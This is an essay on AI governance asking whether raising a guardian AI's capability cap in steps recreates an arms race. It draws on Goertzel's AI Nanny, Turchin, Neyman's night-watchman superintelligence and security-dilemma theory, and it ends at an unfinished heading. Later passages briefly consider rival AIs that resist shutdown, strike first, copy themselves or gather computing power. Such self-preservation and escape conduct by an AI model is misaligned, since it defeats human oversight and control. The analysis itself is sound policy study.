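# Does upgrading a guardian AI step by step recreate an arms race?

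## Guardian AIs, capability caps and the arms-race objection

A guardian AI is an artificial intelligence whose main task is to prevent catastrophes, above all the creation or use of dangerous rival AIs. A ban that every state and company obeys looks unachievable, and nobody yet knows how to build a machine far more intelligent than its makers that reliably does what they want. People who propose a guardian usually want it to hold back dangerous projects while researchers work on that problem. These proposals often limit the guardian's own abilities, since a guardian without limits would itself be the kind of machine people worry about.

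A guardian with a capability limit must still outmatch whatever it guards against, and other AI systems keep improving. According to the arms-race objection, raising the limit to keep up could make the guardian one more competitor in an arms race. If its operators raise the limit whenever a rival (a state, company, criminal group or AI system that the guardian must exceed) grows stronger, rivals may respond by growing stronger still, which gives the operators a reason to raise it again. The objection contains four claims, some of them much easier to believe than others.

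### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known guardian is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* as a way to postpone the Singularity, futurists' name for the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. He argued roughly that nobody can halt the advance of technology, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and money, while people get worse at detecting them in time. He thought a permanent freeze on technology would be undesirable, and that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that people could trust. He concluded that humanity should probably try to build the limited guardian and make use of the delay.

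His sketch of the machine includes these features:

- general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", which he glosses as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes;
- connections to worldwide surveillance systems, and control of a very large force of robots;
- a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals, and another against rapidly modifying its general intelligence;
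- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, admits that the figure of 200 years is arbitrary. He says that people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved, and he also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

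The word "rapidly" limits how fast the Nanny may change, but not how capable it may become. Slow changes add up over two centuries, so a system that improved by one per cent a year would finish its term about seven times as capable as it began (if capability can be multiplied in this way). *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry on the proposal, drops the qualifier and lists a reluctance by the Nanny to increase its intelligence at all. Goertzel's replies to critics also lean toward limiting the level of intelligence. He grants that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent, and thinks humanity should accept that drawback for the duration.

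### One limit, two jobs

A guardian's capability cap is the limit on how capable it may be at a given time. A lower cap is better for the people living under the guardian, because they can more easily inspect, correct or switch off a weaker system. Researchers disagree about how low the cap would have to be. Goertzel describes his AI Nanny as mildly superhuman. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish four levels of intelligence for such a system, starting with a surveillance network that has very little, and place Goertzel's version at the highest level. They think a machine as far above humans as humans are above apes would pose the same control problems as any other strong AI. They also report Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety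 problems of self-improving AI. If that is right, the Nanny would gain researchers very little time, because they would have to do most of the safety work before it could be built.

Rivals push the cap up, because the guardian has to exceed the strongest of them by some superiority margin. If that margin is a factor of two and the strongest rival scores 10 on some scale of capability, the guardian needs a score of 20. Turchin and colleagues hope for a "Goldilocks' path" between the guardian's ability to control research and people's ability to control the guardian. Such a path exists as long as the guardian can police research with less capability than it would take for people to lose control of it. The path narrows each time rivals improve, and nothing guarantees that it will stay open for even two years, let alone 200.

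Goertzel's case for the Nanny rests partly on the premise that small groups will become ever more dangerous. If that trend continues after the Nanny starts work, a guardian of constant strength will face a growing threat. However, the Nanny would have a mandate to stop threatening technologies, and if it succeeded, the trend would end. Goertzel also considers how the Nanny would notice someone building a technology smarter than itself, and compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

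That argument works for people but is weaker for what people build, because chimps do not train machines that might be cleverer than their supervisor, and a large state programme with its own AI systems is not much like a room of chimps. Goertzel allows for this possibility in his reply to Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems of almost any kind will seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applies to AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength, and so not to the Nanny "unless someone managed to sneak past its defenses" and create real competitors. On his own account, then, the appearance of near-equals would bring back the pressures to seize power that he thought his design could ignore, so a race would make the guardian less trustworthy as well as more capable.

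### Three ways to set the cap

The simplest policy is to set a cap and never change it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) recommends something like this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reason across domains as people do. Designers would restrict its memory, clock speed or electricity to keep it at or below the ability of an average person. The proposal is meant to keep one machine under human control, not to create a guardian, and a system this limited could hardly police a laboratory working on a more capable one. The paper also points out that an AI whose hardware limits it to human speed could still think better than any human, so capping one resource may not cap the system's intelligence.

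The opposite policy is to let the guardian improve itself freely. Eric Neyman's 2025 proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, does this (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), but it assumes that people have largely worked out how to make AIs trustworthy. Without that assumption, free self-improvement removes the protection the cap was meant to give. Max Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", summarised by Conn (2017) in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, is a superintelligence from the outset. It interferes only as much as it must to prevent another one, but technological progress stalls permanently as a result. A guardian that was free to improve itself might also choose not to. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI that can improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvement would produce.

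The middle policy, which is the target of the arms-race objection, is to keep the cap low and raise it in steps when threats grow. The upgrade rule is the condition under which the operators raise the cap. A simple rule would hold the guardian at twice the capability of its strongest rival and no higher. The appeal is that the guardian is never more dangerous than it has to be.

But the upgrade rule has an odd trigger for a safety measure. Operators have to raise the guardian's cap when a rival gets stronger, even though the rival's progress is no evidence that they can control a stronger guardian. By contrast, Keep the Future Human, a proposal to limit the computing power available to AI systems in general, lets authorities tighten the limit as algorithms improve, or relax it only after judging that to be safe.

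### A guardian without general intelligence

To escape the bind, Alexey Turchin proposes a guardian made of narrow AI in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), objecting that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control. Narrow AI systems outperform people at particular tasks, such as sifting surveillance data or breaking codes, but have no general intelligence. In Turchin's scheme, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower first uses narrow AI to win a decisive lead, an advantage so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it. The service then turns its systems into an "AI police" that watches everyone who might build a dangerous AI and stops them. Turchin describes this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but declines to recommend it, and he warns that a misjudged attempt could start a world war.

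A narrow guardian removes the worry that it will outthink its operators in general, but it still needs to be superior to the rival AIs it must contain. Turchin expects any lead from narrow AI to be temporary, and suggests that it might last no more than a year. Even if the plan succeeds, he thinks, a world authority that refuses more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, and one that adopts it has to solve the control problem after all. Under an upgrade rule, this guardian would mostly gain data, sensors and legal access, so any escalation would take the form of ever wider surveillance. Turchin's plan also relied on narrow AI advancing while general AI lagged, but the strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, so a narrow guardian would have to contain rivals more versatile than itself.

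### The objection, premise by premise

No single work appears to state the arms-race objection to stepwise upgrades from beginning to end. The argument has to draw on several literatures: the proposals for guardians and their critics, the study of security competition between states, the mathematics of arms races, and research on policies that tighten in a crisis and never loosen. Put together, it runs:

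1. The cap rises when rivals' capability rises.
2. Rivals respond to each rise in the cap by increasing their own capability.
3. Their responses are strong enough to trigger further rises.
4. Rises are rarely reversed.

Therefore the cap drifts upward, and the guardian ends up in the race that its makers wanted it to prevent.

Premise 1 is true by design because it restates the upgrade rule. In practice, though, operators can act only on estimates of what rivals can do, and rivals have reasons to mislead them. Turchin gives the example of the Soviet Union, which hinted in 1947, two years before its first test, that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. A cautious operator who believes such a hint raises the cap in response to a threat that does not exist yet.

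Premise 2 relies on what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps that one party takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Writers on AI have made similar claims, though about states that race for dominance and not about a capped guardian. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a Western race to AGI, argues that such a strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will follow it too. Turchin and colleagues warn that a state which deliberately creates an AI to suppress everyone else's might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. If a rival responds to the guardian by racing, the threat grows and the upgrade rule raises the cap. Sabotage may instead weaken the guardian, which is a serious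 problem but not yet an arms race in capability. Premise 2 therefore requires evidence that rivals would respond by building more capable AI, not only that they would feel threatened.

The issue in premise 3 is how large the rivals' response is. Suppose the guardian again has a margin of two, and the strongest rival goes from 10 to 12 for reasons unrelated to the guardian. The cap then rises from 20 to 24. If rivals answer that rise of four by adding one, the cap goes to 26. If they answer the next rise of two by adding a half, it goes to 27, and the steps keep shrinking until the rival settles at 14 and the guardian at 28. The race dies out even though both sides react to each other at every step. If rivals instead add two for every four that the guardian gains, the steps never shrink and the cap never settles. It also matters which rival responds, because a laggard that doubles its efforts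 but still trails the strongest rival does not trigger the rule.

Premise 4 is that the process is a ratchet: the cap rises under pressure and does not come back down when the pressure ends. This matters when a threat has passed and the operators could in principle lower the cap, for example because a rival has collapsed or signed a treaty. It has no bearing on how a race starts.

Several weaker conclusions follow from fewer premises, so finding one premise implausible is not enough reason to dismiss the whole objection.

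| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the cap keeps rising | 1 | Rivals that keep improving whatever the guardian does |
| Residue: one scare leaves the cap permanently higher | 1 and 4 | A temporary rise in the threat |
| Provocation: upgrades make rivals stronger than they would otherwise be | 1 and 2 | An initial rise in the threat |
| Spiral: upgrades and responses keep each other going | 1, 2 and 3 | An initial rise in the threat |
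| The full objection: a race whose results outlast it | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | An initial rise in the threat |

Drift is the easiest of these to defend. It does not need premise 2, because rivals may ignore the guardian and improve simply because better AI makes money or wins elections. Background growth is the rise in rivals' capability that would happen even if the guardian never changed. With enough of it, the upgrade rule raises the cap above any level that people first thought safe. If the threat goes up and down, drift also needs premise 4, because otherwise the cap would follow the threat back down. A defender of stepwise upgrades who shows that rivals never react to the guardian has therefore answered the charge of starting an arms race, but the upgrades would still be moving the guardian out of human control.

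The difference between drift and a spiral also affects what the operators should do, although the two look alike from outside because the cap and the rivals' capabilities rise together in both. If background growth causes the rise, freezing the cap slows nobody down and leaves the guardian too weak for its job. In a spiral, freezing the cap would remove part of the rivals' reason to grow.

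## Why a rival might answer a defensive upgrade

According to premise 2, rivals build more capable AI because the guardian's operators have raised its cap. It is not obvious why rivals would do this if the operators mean no harm and say so. The security dilemma offers an explanation that requires neither side to be greedy or foolish, although political scientists developed it for states and armies. John Herz named it in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to worry about being attacked, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and gather power too. Both keep doing so because neither ever feels entirely secure.

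Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when this happens and how badly. He notes that people can usually protect themselves without alarming others, for example by putting bars on their windows, but that states often cannot. Britain before the First World War lived on imports and needed a navy that could prevent a blockade, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off other countries' trade. British ministers saw the fleet as protection, since no victory at sea would bring them closer to Berlin, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could take their colonies and trade hostage. Better knowledge of British intentions would have given Germany only limited reassurance because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

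A guardian AI under an upgrade rule resembles the British navy. Its operators must keep it ahead of the strongest rival, and to stop other people's projects it needs some ability to reach into their networks or territory. Jervis thinks a state can be hard to conquer without frightening anyone if its strength is passive, as with an island or a defensible border. But a state that is safe because it is more powerful than most others can use that safety to exploit them, so the weaker ones grow apprehensive and arm. A guardian with a required superiority margin is not like an island in this sense, though one that only protected its owners' computers might be.

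### When defence looks like attack

In Jervis's account, how strongly others react depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory or to hold one's own. His rough test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack. If it can spend less, each reaction is smaller than the step that provoked it, and both sides settle down. An advantage for defence therefore weakens rivals' responses but does not prevent them, which helps the critic of premise 3 more than the critic of premise 2.

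The other variable is whether the arms a state needs to defend itself differ from those it would need to attack. If they do, a state can make itself safer without making anyone else less safe, and other states can infer something about its plans from what it buys. The two variables produce four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and arms races are likely | A security dilemma, but a mild one; peaceful states can often be safe at the same time |
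| **Defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history, defence has had the advantage but states have struggled to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He thinks Europe before 1914 came close to a more dangerous case, in which weapons are just as hard to tell apart but attack has the advantage. Much of the danger in 1914 came from statesmen's mistaken belief that attack would keep succeeding as it had in Bismarck's quick, easy wars, which made them react sharply to each other's military budgets. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but this became clear only after the war had begun. Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence, so governments will have to act on guesses about as reliable as those made before 1914.

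### Three upgrades and how they look from outside

Diplomats between the world wars spent years trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones and mostly failed. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis grants that the two can't be cleanly separated but finds some useful signs. Weapons that cannot move, such as forts, are defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Applying these signs to three upgrades that operators might add to a guardian gives different results.

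An upgrade might make the guardian better at finding and repairing software flaws. A repair protects whoever installs it and cannot hurt anyone, and if the operators publish their repairs, rivals' computers become safer too. But until a repair exists, anyone who knows about a flaw can use it for a surprise attack. If the operators disclose the flaws they find, and people install repairs faster than attackers can exploit the flaws, the upgrade belongs in the doubly stable case. If the operators keep some flaws secret for use against dangerous projects, it belongs in the doubly dangerous one. Operators whose guardian has orders to stop such projects have a good reason to keep a few, and a rival can see the repairs they publish but not the flaws they hold back.

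Wider surveillance is also ambiguous. Jervis counts systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive, since they do not make a first strike easier. He treats equipment for hunting submarines as offensive, because nuclear powers rely on missile submarines to strike back, and whoever can find them can threaten that ability. Meters that a government has agreed to install in its own data centres look like a warning system. A network that searches the whole world for hidden data centres looks more like submarine hunting, and might also be able to find submarines. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report analysts' worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could prevent this. A rival government could feel uneasy about the network even if that dispute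 remains unsettled.

Surveillance also tends to spread. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new area to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further away from India. Jervis uses the complaint to show how a defensive perimeter can expand on its own. A guardian's watch list could grow in the same way, even if no rival had done anything.

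Higher general reasoning ability is the hardest upgrade for a rival to read as defensive. Most of the reasons appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and security. Sarah Kreps notes that AI progress can't be counted the way missiles can, because it depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the same general system could plan an economy or a war. They also expect AI to let armies convert civilian tools to military use in hours instead of the months it once took, though this is a projection.

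Inspection would do little to reassure a rival. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could not check an agreement without learning the other side's economic and military secrets. A guardian's operators, even if honest, also could not show that its new ability is useful only for policing, because they would not know everything the upgraded system can do.

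They suggest that leading states and companies agree on visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as special hardware or embedded digital marks. There is a decent precedent for this. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had the same deployment patterns in the 1960s, until policymakers made them easy to tell apart by putting the missiles in remote underground silos and leaving the space rockets above ground. A rival could use such a mark to identify the guardian, but not to learn whether the guardian will stick to its job, which is the rival's larger concern.

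An upgrade rule written only in terms of "capability" is therefore likely to increase what rivals find hardest to interpret. Whether the guardian is then in the doubly dangerous case or the milder one next to it depends on whether defence against a stronger AI is feasible, which no one can say with much confidence.

### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contains two models that could explain why a rival builds after an upgrade. In the spiral model, both sides want only security. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful, assumes the other side knows it too, and so takes the other's arming as a sign of hostility. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article by Charles Glaser, describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model, so a spiral does not depend on anyone misreading the situation.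 In the deterrence model, the other side wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Firmness works against such a rival, while reassurance invites further demands. In the spiral model, reassurance is the right policy and firmness makes the spiral worse.

At first, the operators can't tell the two cases apart, because in both they upgraded and the rival then built up. Jervis warns that a heavily armed state may be merely insecure, and that such a state will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and respond in kind if they confront it. Under the upgrade rule, the operators always confront the rival, answering every increase with one of their own, whatever caused it. The rule's designers have therefore in effect assumed the deterrence model before meeting the rival.

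Rivals may take a guardian's margin of superiority as evidence that its operators intend to attack. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in 1939 that Germany was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that it was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. He was right about Germany. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman reasoned similarly about the United States, which had insisted that Japan's heavy cruiser fleet be 60 per cent the size of its own, not 70. He said that Americans must want the difference in order to be able to attack. Jervis, who reports both episodes, cautions that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. If a guardian is already twice as capable as its strongest rival, each upgrade gives rivals reason to ask,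 as Chamberlain did, why its operators want more.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory, is more hopeful that a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) he argues that states seeking only security can usually recognise one another, for example from how a government treats its minorities and its weaker neighbours. His later book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) analyses how states reassure each other through costly signals, which are gestures a peaceful state can make but an aggressive one would find too risky. A well-known example is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops.

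A small example shows the logic. Suppose that winning the other side's trust is worth 5 to a state of either kind. Scrapping its tank divisions costs a peaceful state 3, because it was never going to invade anyone, and costs an aggressive state 8, because it was. Only the peaceful state will scrap them, so a rival that watches it happen learns something. A mere promise costs both kinds of state nothing, and the rival learns nothing from it. (An aggressor may value trust more highly, because it can exploit it, and then the sacrifice has to be larger.)

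Guardian operators would have trouble signalling defensive intent the way a state can by giving up tank divisions. The signal works only if they give up something that matters more for attack than for defence, and general reasoning ability cannot be divided that way. They could publish every software flaw they find, or give rivals a share in the power to switch the guardian off. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists the option of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack so that China could feel safer. He also observes that nobody can maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. The upgrade rule makes this conflict sharper than usual, because whatever the operators give up to reassure a rival may reduce the superiority that the rule requires them to maintain.

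### How much depends on who the rival is

States fit the theory best, and several recent papers apply it to them. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of one country reaching superintelligence first could create an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. Kreps also thinks AI worsens the dilemma, because states cannot verify one another's capabilities, and concludes that a fast and fairly transparent advance would be safer than a slow and opaque one. Miles Brundage, in the chapter after hers, considers speed dangerous because rushing competitors cut corners on safety.

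The evidence for these arguments is thin. No guardian exists yet, so nobody has seen a rival respond to an upgrade, and none of these papers measures how one state's AI effort changed in response to another's. Vaynman and Volpe draw on a comparison of major weapon technologies over the past 150 years, which provides evidence about ships, aircraft and missiles, but they have to extrapolate to AI. They also point out that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on advanced chips. This shows that the restrictions did not stop China, but it doesn't show whether they made China try harder, which would bear more directly on premise 2.

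The limited evidence on present behaviour counts mildly against a strong reaction. In 2024 an American commission recommended a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor Chinese public behaviour that would fit such a race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the race story. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. However, a secret programme would not show up in public behaviour, and talk of winning is a weaker provocation than a guardian AI with orders to police everyone else's AI.

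Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States could preserve its ability to retaliate by constantly inventing new means of attack with AI's help. They say there is an obvious risk that this could invite a destabilising arms race, but they do not estimate how large that risk is.

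A company is less likely to respond out of fear. It has no borders to defend, and it improves its models mainly to win customers and keep up with competitors, which counts as background growth. An upgrade could still prompt a response in two situations. If the guardian's operator also sells AI, each upgrade may become a better product, and competitors will respond as they would to any other product. And if a company expects a stronger guardian to restrict what it may build, it might hurry to finish before the restriction takes effect. But companies can also respond by cooperating. Vaynman and Volpe cite past cases in which firms joined restrictive groups to gain higher prices or keep access to valuable markets.

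The guardian really is a criminal group's enemy, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up and no security dilemma in the strict sense, though the group may still adapt. Such groups can adopt a technology quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. These counts show adoption, which need not be a reaction to better defences, and the paper adds that what has spread so far is human skill, not knowledge of AI. A cartel is also unlikely to be the strongest rival, so its efforts would not usually trigger the upgrade rule unless it stole or downloaded a leading model.

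The larger danger from small rivals may be that others see the response to them. Kempkey and colleagues judge that minor wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI because they display new capabilities. An upgrade that the operators intend for criminals is equally visible to governments, which may respond even though it isn't aimed at them.

Specialists disagree about whether a rival AI would respond to threats at all. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour, and that an AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that make this work. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and both have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. These accounts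 are hard to reconcile, because an AI that calculates carefully enough to be provoked by an upgrade could presumably also be deterred by one, at least in some circumstances, while an AI that ignores threats would keep growing whatever the guardian did. Salib argues that an AI may fear its own improved successors, so a third possibility is that it would answer an upgrade by gathering computing power or copying itself without making itself more intelligent.

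### If rivals know that every step will be matched

There is a serious argument that the upgrade rule would discourage rivals from responding, rather than provoke them as it has seemed to so far, provided that the operators publish the rule in advance and everyone believes it.

Suppose the margin is two, so the published rule keeps the guardian twice as capable as its strongest rival. The rival stands at 10, the guardian at 20, and the rival is considering an expensive programme to reach 15. If the guardian stayed at 20, the rival would go from half the guardian's capability to three quarters of it, which might be worth a great deal. Under the rule, the guardian goes to 30, so the rival is back at half and has paid for the programme without gaining anything. The same holds whatever level the rival aims for, because the ratio never changes. A rival that understands this will not start. Because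 everyone knows the cap would rise in response to a rival's progress, no upgrade takes place and the cap stays low.

On this view, premise 2 gets the order of events wrong. The rival considers how the guardian would answer before deciding what to build, so there may be no first step for anyone to react to. There is some historical support for this. Jervis notes that a nuclear power can cancel another's attempt to disarm it by spending much less on protecting its own missiles than the other spends on the attempt, so the attempt has little point. He also cites the Washington naval agreements of 1922, in which Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Rivals can accept a fixed, unequal ratio if it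 leaves the weaker side safe.

The Pacific Ocean gave Japan much of its protection. An American fleet would have had to cross it without fortified bases, under attack from cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the treaty did not limit. A rival with half the guardian's capability has no obvious comparable protection. Matching, which takes little effort in the nuclear example, is also harder here because the guardian must gain two units for every one that the rival adds.

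The argument also assumes that the operators can match a rival's upgrade quickly. If a rival can double its capability in six months and the operators take six months to approve and test an upgrade, the guardian's twofold advantage is gone by the time they finish. A rival that expects this delay may decide to upgrade for the sake of a few months near equality, especially if it thinks it could use them to win a decisive lead.

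Speed would not help if the rival doubted that the upgrade would come. Mueller points out that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out hurts the person who makes them. Raising the cap hurts the operators, who kept it low because they feared losing control of a stronger guardian, so a rival might reasonably expect them to hesitate. Mueller mentions automation as the ultimate way to make a threat credible, and his example is the doomsday machine. The operators could remove the rival's doubt by making upgrades automatic, but then nobody would check whether the next upgrade is safe.

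Matching also doesn't deter a rival that wants something other than an advantage over the guardian. A company that goes from 10 to 12 to beat a competitor at 8 keeps its lead over that competitor even after the guardian goes to 24. Cures, profits and better weapons to use against a neighbour are worth having however far ahead the guardian is. The competitor at 8 can now also grow to 12 without any response, because the guardian matches only the leading rival. Mueller makes a similar point about explicit red lines, from which an opponent can learn how close it can safely come.

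A rival that fears the guardian itself has a reason for restraint if it trusts the rule, because each unit of capability it adds lets the guardian add two. But the rule ties the cap to the strongest rival, so a government that holds back may still face a stronger guardian because a company on another continent did not. The rival may also suspect that future operators will drop the rule. Or it may want some absolute level of capability, enough to notice intrusions into its networks or keep its nuclear forces hidden, and pursue it however the guardian responds. Jervis similarly says that the number of missile submarines a state needs depends on how much destruction will deter an enemy, not on how many submarines the enemy has.

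The strongest objection to publishing the rule is that rivals can hide their programmes. Generous and colleagues write that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught, and Vaynman and Volpe warn that visible commercial progress could serve as cover for military work. Because the rule responds only to what the operators can see, it also gives a rival that wants to grow a reason to do so in secret. If the operators, knowing this, raise their estimates slightly to allow for what they may have missed, they will upgrade the guardian even against rivals that have built nothing. A rival that expects the upgrade anyway then no longer gains anything by holding back.

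## Whether a guardian can stop its rivals instead of racing them

A defender of stepwise upgrades can accept that rivals will feel threatened and still reject the comparison with an arms race. In an arms race, both sides are free to keep building. A guardian's job is to stop dangerous building, so its rivals may be unable to respond to an upgrade even if they want to. Similarly, police who hear that a gang is buying machine guns don't need to buy more of their own, because they can arrest the gang. Goertzel relies on this idea when he compares the AI Nanny to someone supervising chimps. To stop human projects this way, a guardian needs early detection, a large enough lead and the authority to intervene.

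The faster a rival project can move, the earlier a guardian must detect it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation of AIs without human researchers. It notes that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that speed, a project six months behind a guardian that had stopped advancing would catch up in less than three weeks, which could fall entirely between monthly inspections.

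The guardian's lead has to be large enough for it to win if the rival project's owners resist. A guardian that scores twice as high as its strongest rival on some scale of capability might still be unable to stop a nuclear-armed state that refuses to admit inspectors. The chimp comparison works because the supervisor is far more capable than the chimps, who have no idea what it is doing. An upgrade rule that holds the guardian at twice its strongest rival's capability deliberately gives up such a large gap to keep the guardian controllable.

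Goertzel concedes that setting up a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He finds both conceivable and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the dangers. The first route risks a pre-emptive strike, a danger Turchin and colleagues raised.

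A guardian that meets all three conditions will rarely use its upgrade rule, because it stops rivals before they grow strong enough to trigger a rise in the cap. Operators who repeatedly raise the cap should therefore suspect that enforcement is failing, unless the guardian is letting others grow on purpose.

### A watchman that raises the ceiling

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a guardian of that permissive kind. The name comes from the night-watchman state, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Neyman's superintelligence would do this for countries. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crime to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would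 fail. If Russia went ahead, the superintelligence would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman imagines a world in which the United States and China are racing, and superintelligence is likely to arrive within a year or two of a time when people still make most important decisions. The watchman would be central to a treaty between the major powers, which would first agree on a written list of its duties and then observe its training closely enough to know that nobody had built in a back door. He compares this bargaining to the negotiations over the American constitution, when states compromised on the slave trade and on representation because many possible compromises were better than no union. He accepts that China might demand an exemption for Taiwan.

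This would give the watchman authority by consent, if the powers agreed to it. One commenter on the proposal doubts that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Another points out that the possibility of war shapes what countries can get from each other in negotiations today. A ban on war would change what happens when talks fail, and countries that expect to lose from that might refuse to sign.

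Neyman thinks other superintelligences are the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace. The watchman would either prevent training runs that might produce one or audit the new system to make sure it would not do anything the watchman would want to stop. Countries may dislike this, since they will want powerful AI of their own. He therefore gives the watchman a duty to improve itself, or to build stronger versions of itself, so that it can safely raise the ceiling on how capable other AI systems may be.

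He does not say how far ahead the guardian must stay. Suppose it must be twice as capable as anything else, and improves by 20 per cent each round.

| What happens | Watchman | Permitted ceiling | Strongest other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others have built up to the ceiling | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The watchman improves itself | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| Others build up to the new ceiling | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| The watchman improves itself again | 28.8 | 14.4 | 12 |
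| Others follow | 28.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

After ten such rounds, the guardian has a capability of about 124 and the ceiling is about 62. Nobody has threatened anybody, but someone who saw only the two columns of capabilities could not tell this from an arms race. Each side's steps also depend on the other's, because countries build when the ceiling rises, and the guardian raises the ceiling because countries want to build.

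This is safer than the upgrade rule because the watchman moves before its rivals, so its margin never falls below two. Under the upgrade rule, a rival advances first and the guardian's margin shrinks until the operators catch up. The watchman can also stop and leave the ceiling where it is if the next improvement looks risky. The only downside is that countries wait longer for better AI, whereas an operator who skips a step under the upgrade rule gets a guardian too weak for its job.

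For Neyman, the purpose is to raise capabilities step by step. Otherwise the watchman would freeze technology, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper does, and would have a harder time winning support. But raising capabilities is harmless only if people can trust the watchman at every new level. Neyman assumes they can, but supporters of a capability cap do not share that assumption. He suggests a conventional treaty instead for a world in which AI advances fairly gradually and people do not fully trust it. The treaty would let the major powers build stronger systems step by step while checking each other's training.

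The watchman might also find it hard to stop in practice. Countries at the ceiling still compete with one another. A country with more computing power than its neighbours would reach a higher ceiling first, so it would press for an increase while they pressed for delay. A system that passes an audit may also, apparently, be as capable as the watchman. The margin then matters less, but the watchman has to judge the intentions of a near-equal, which is much harder than judging those of a system half as capable.

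### Two watchmen

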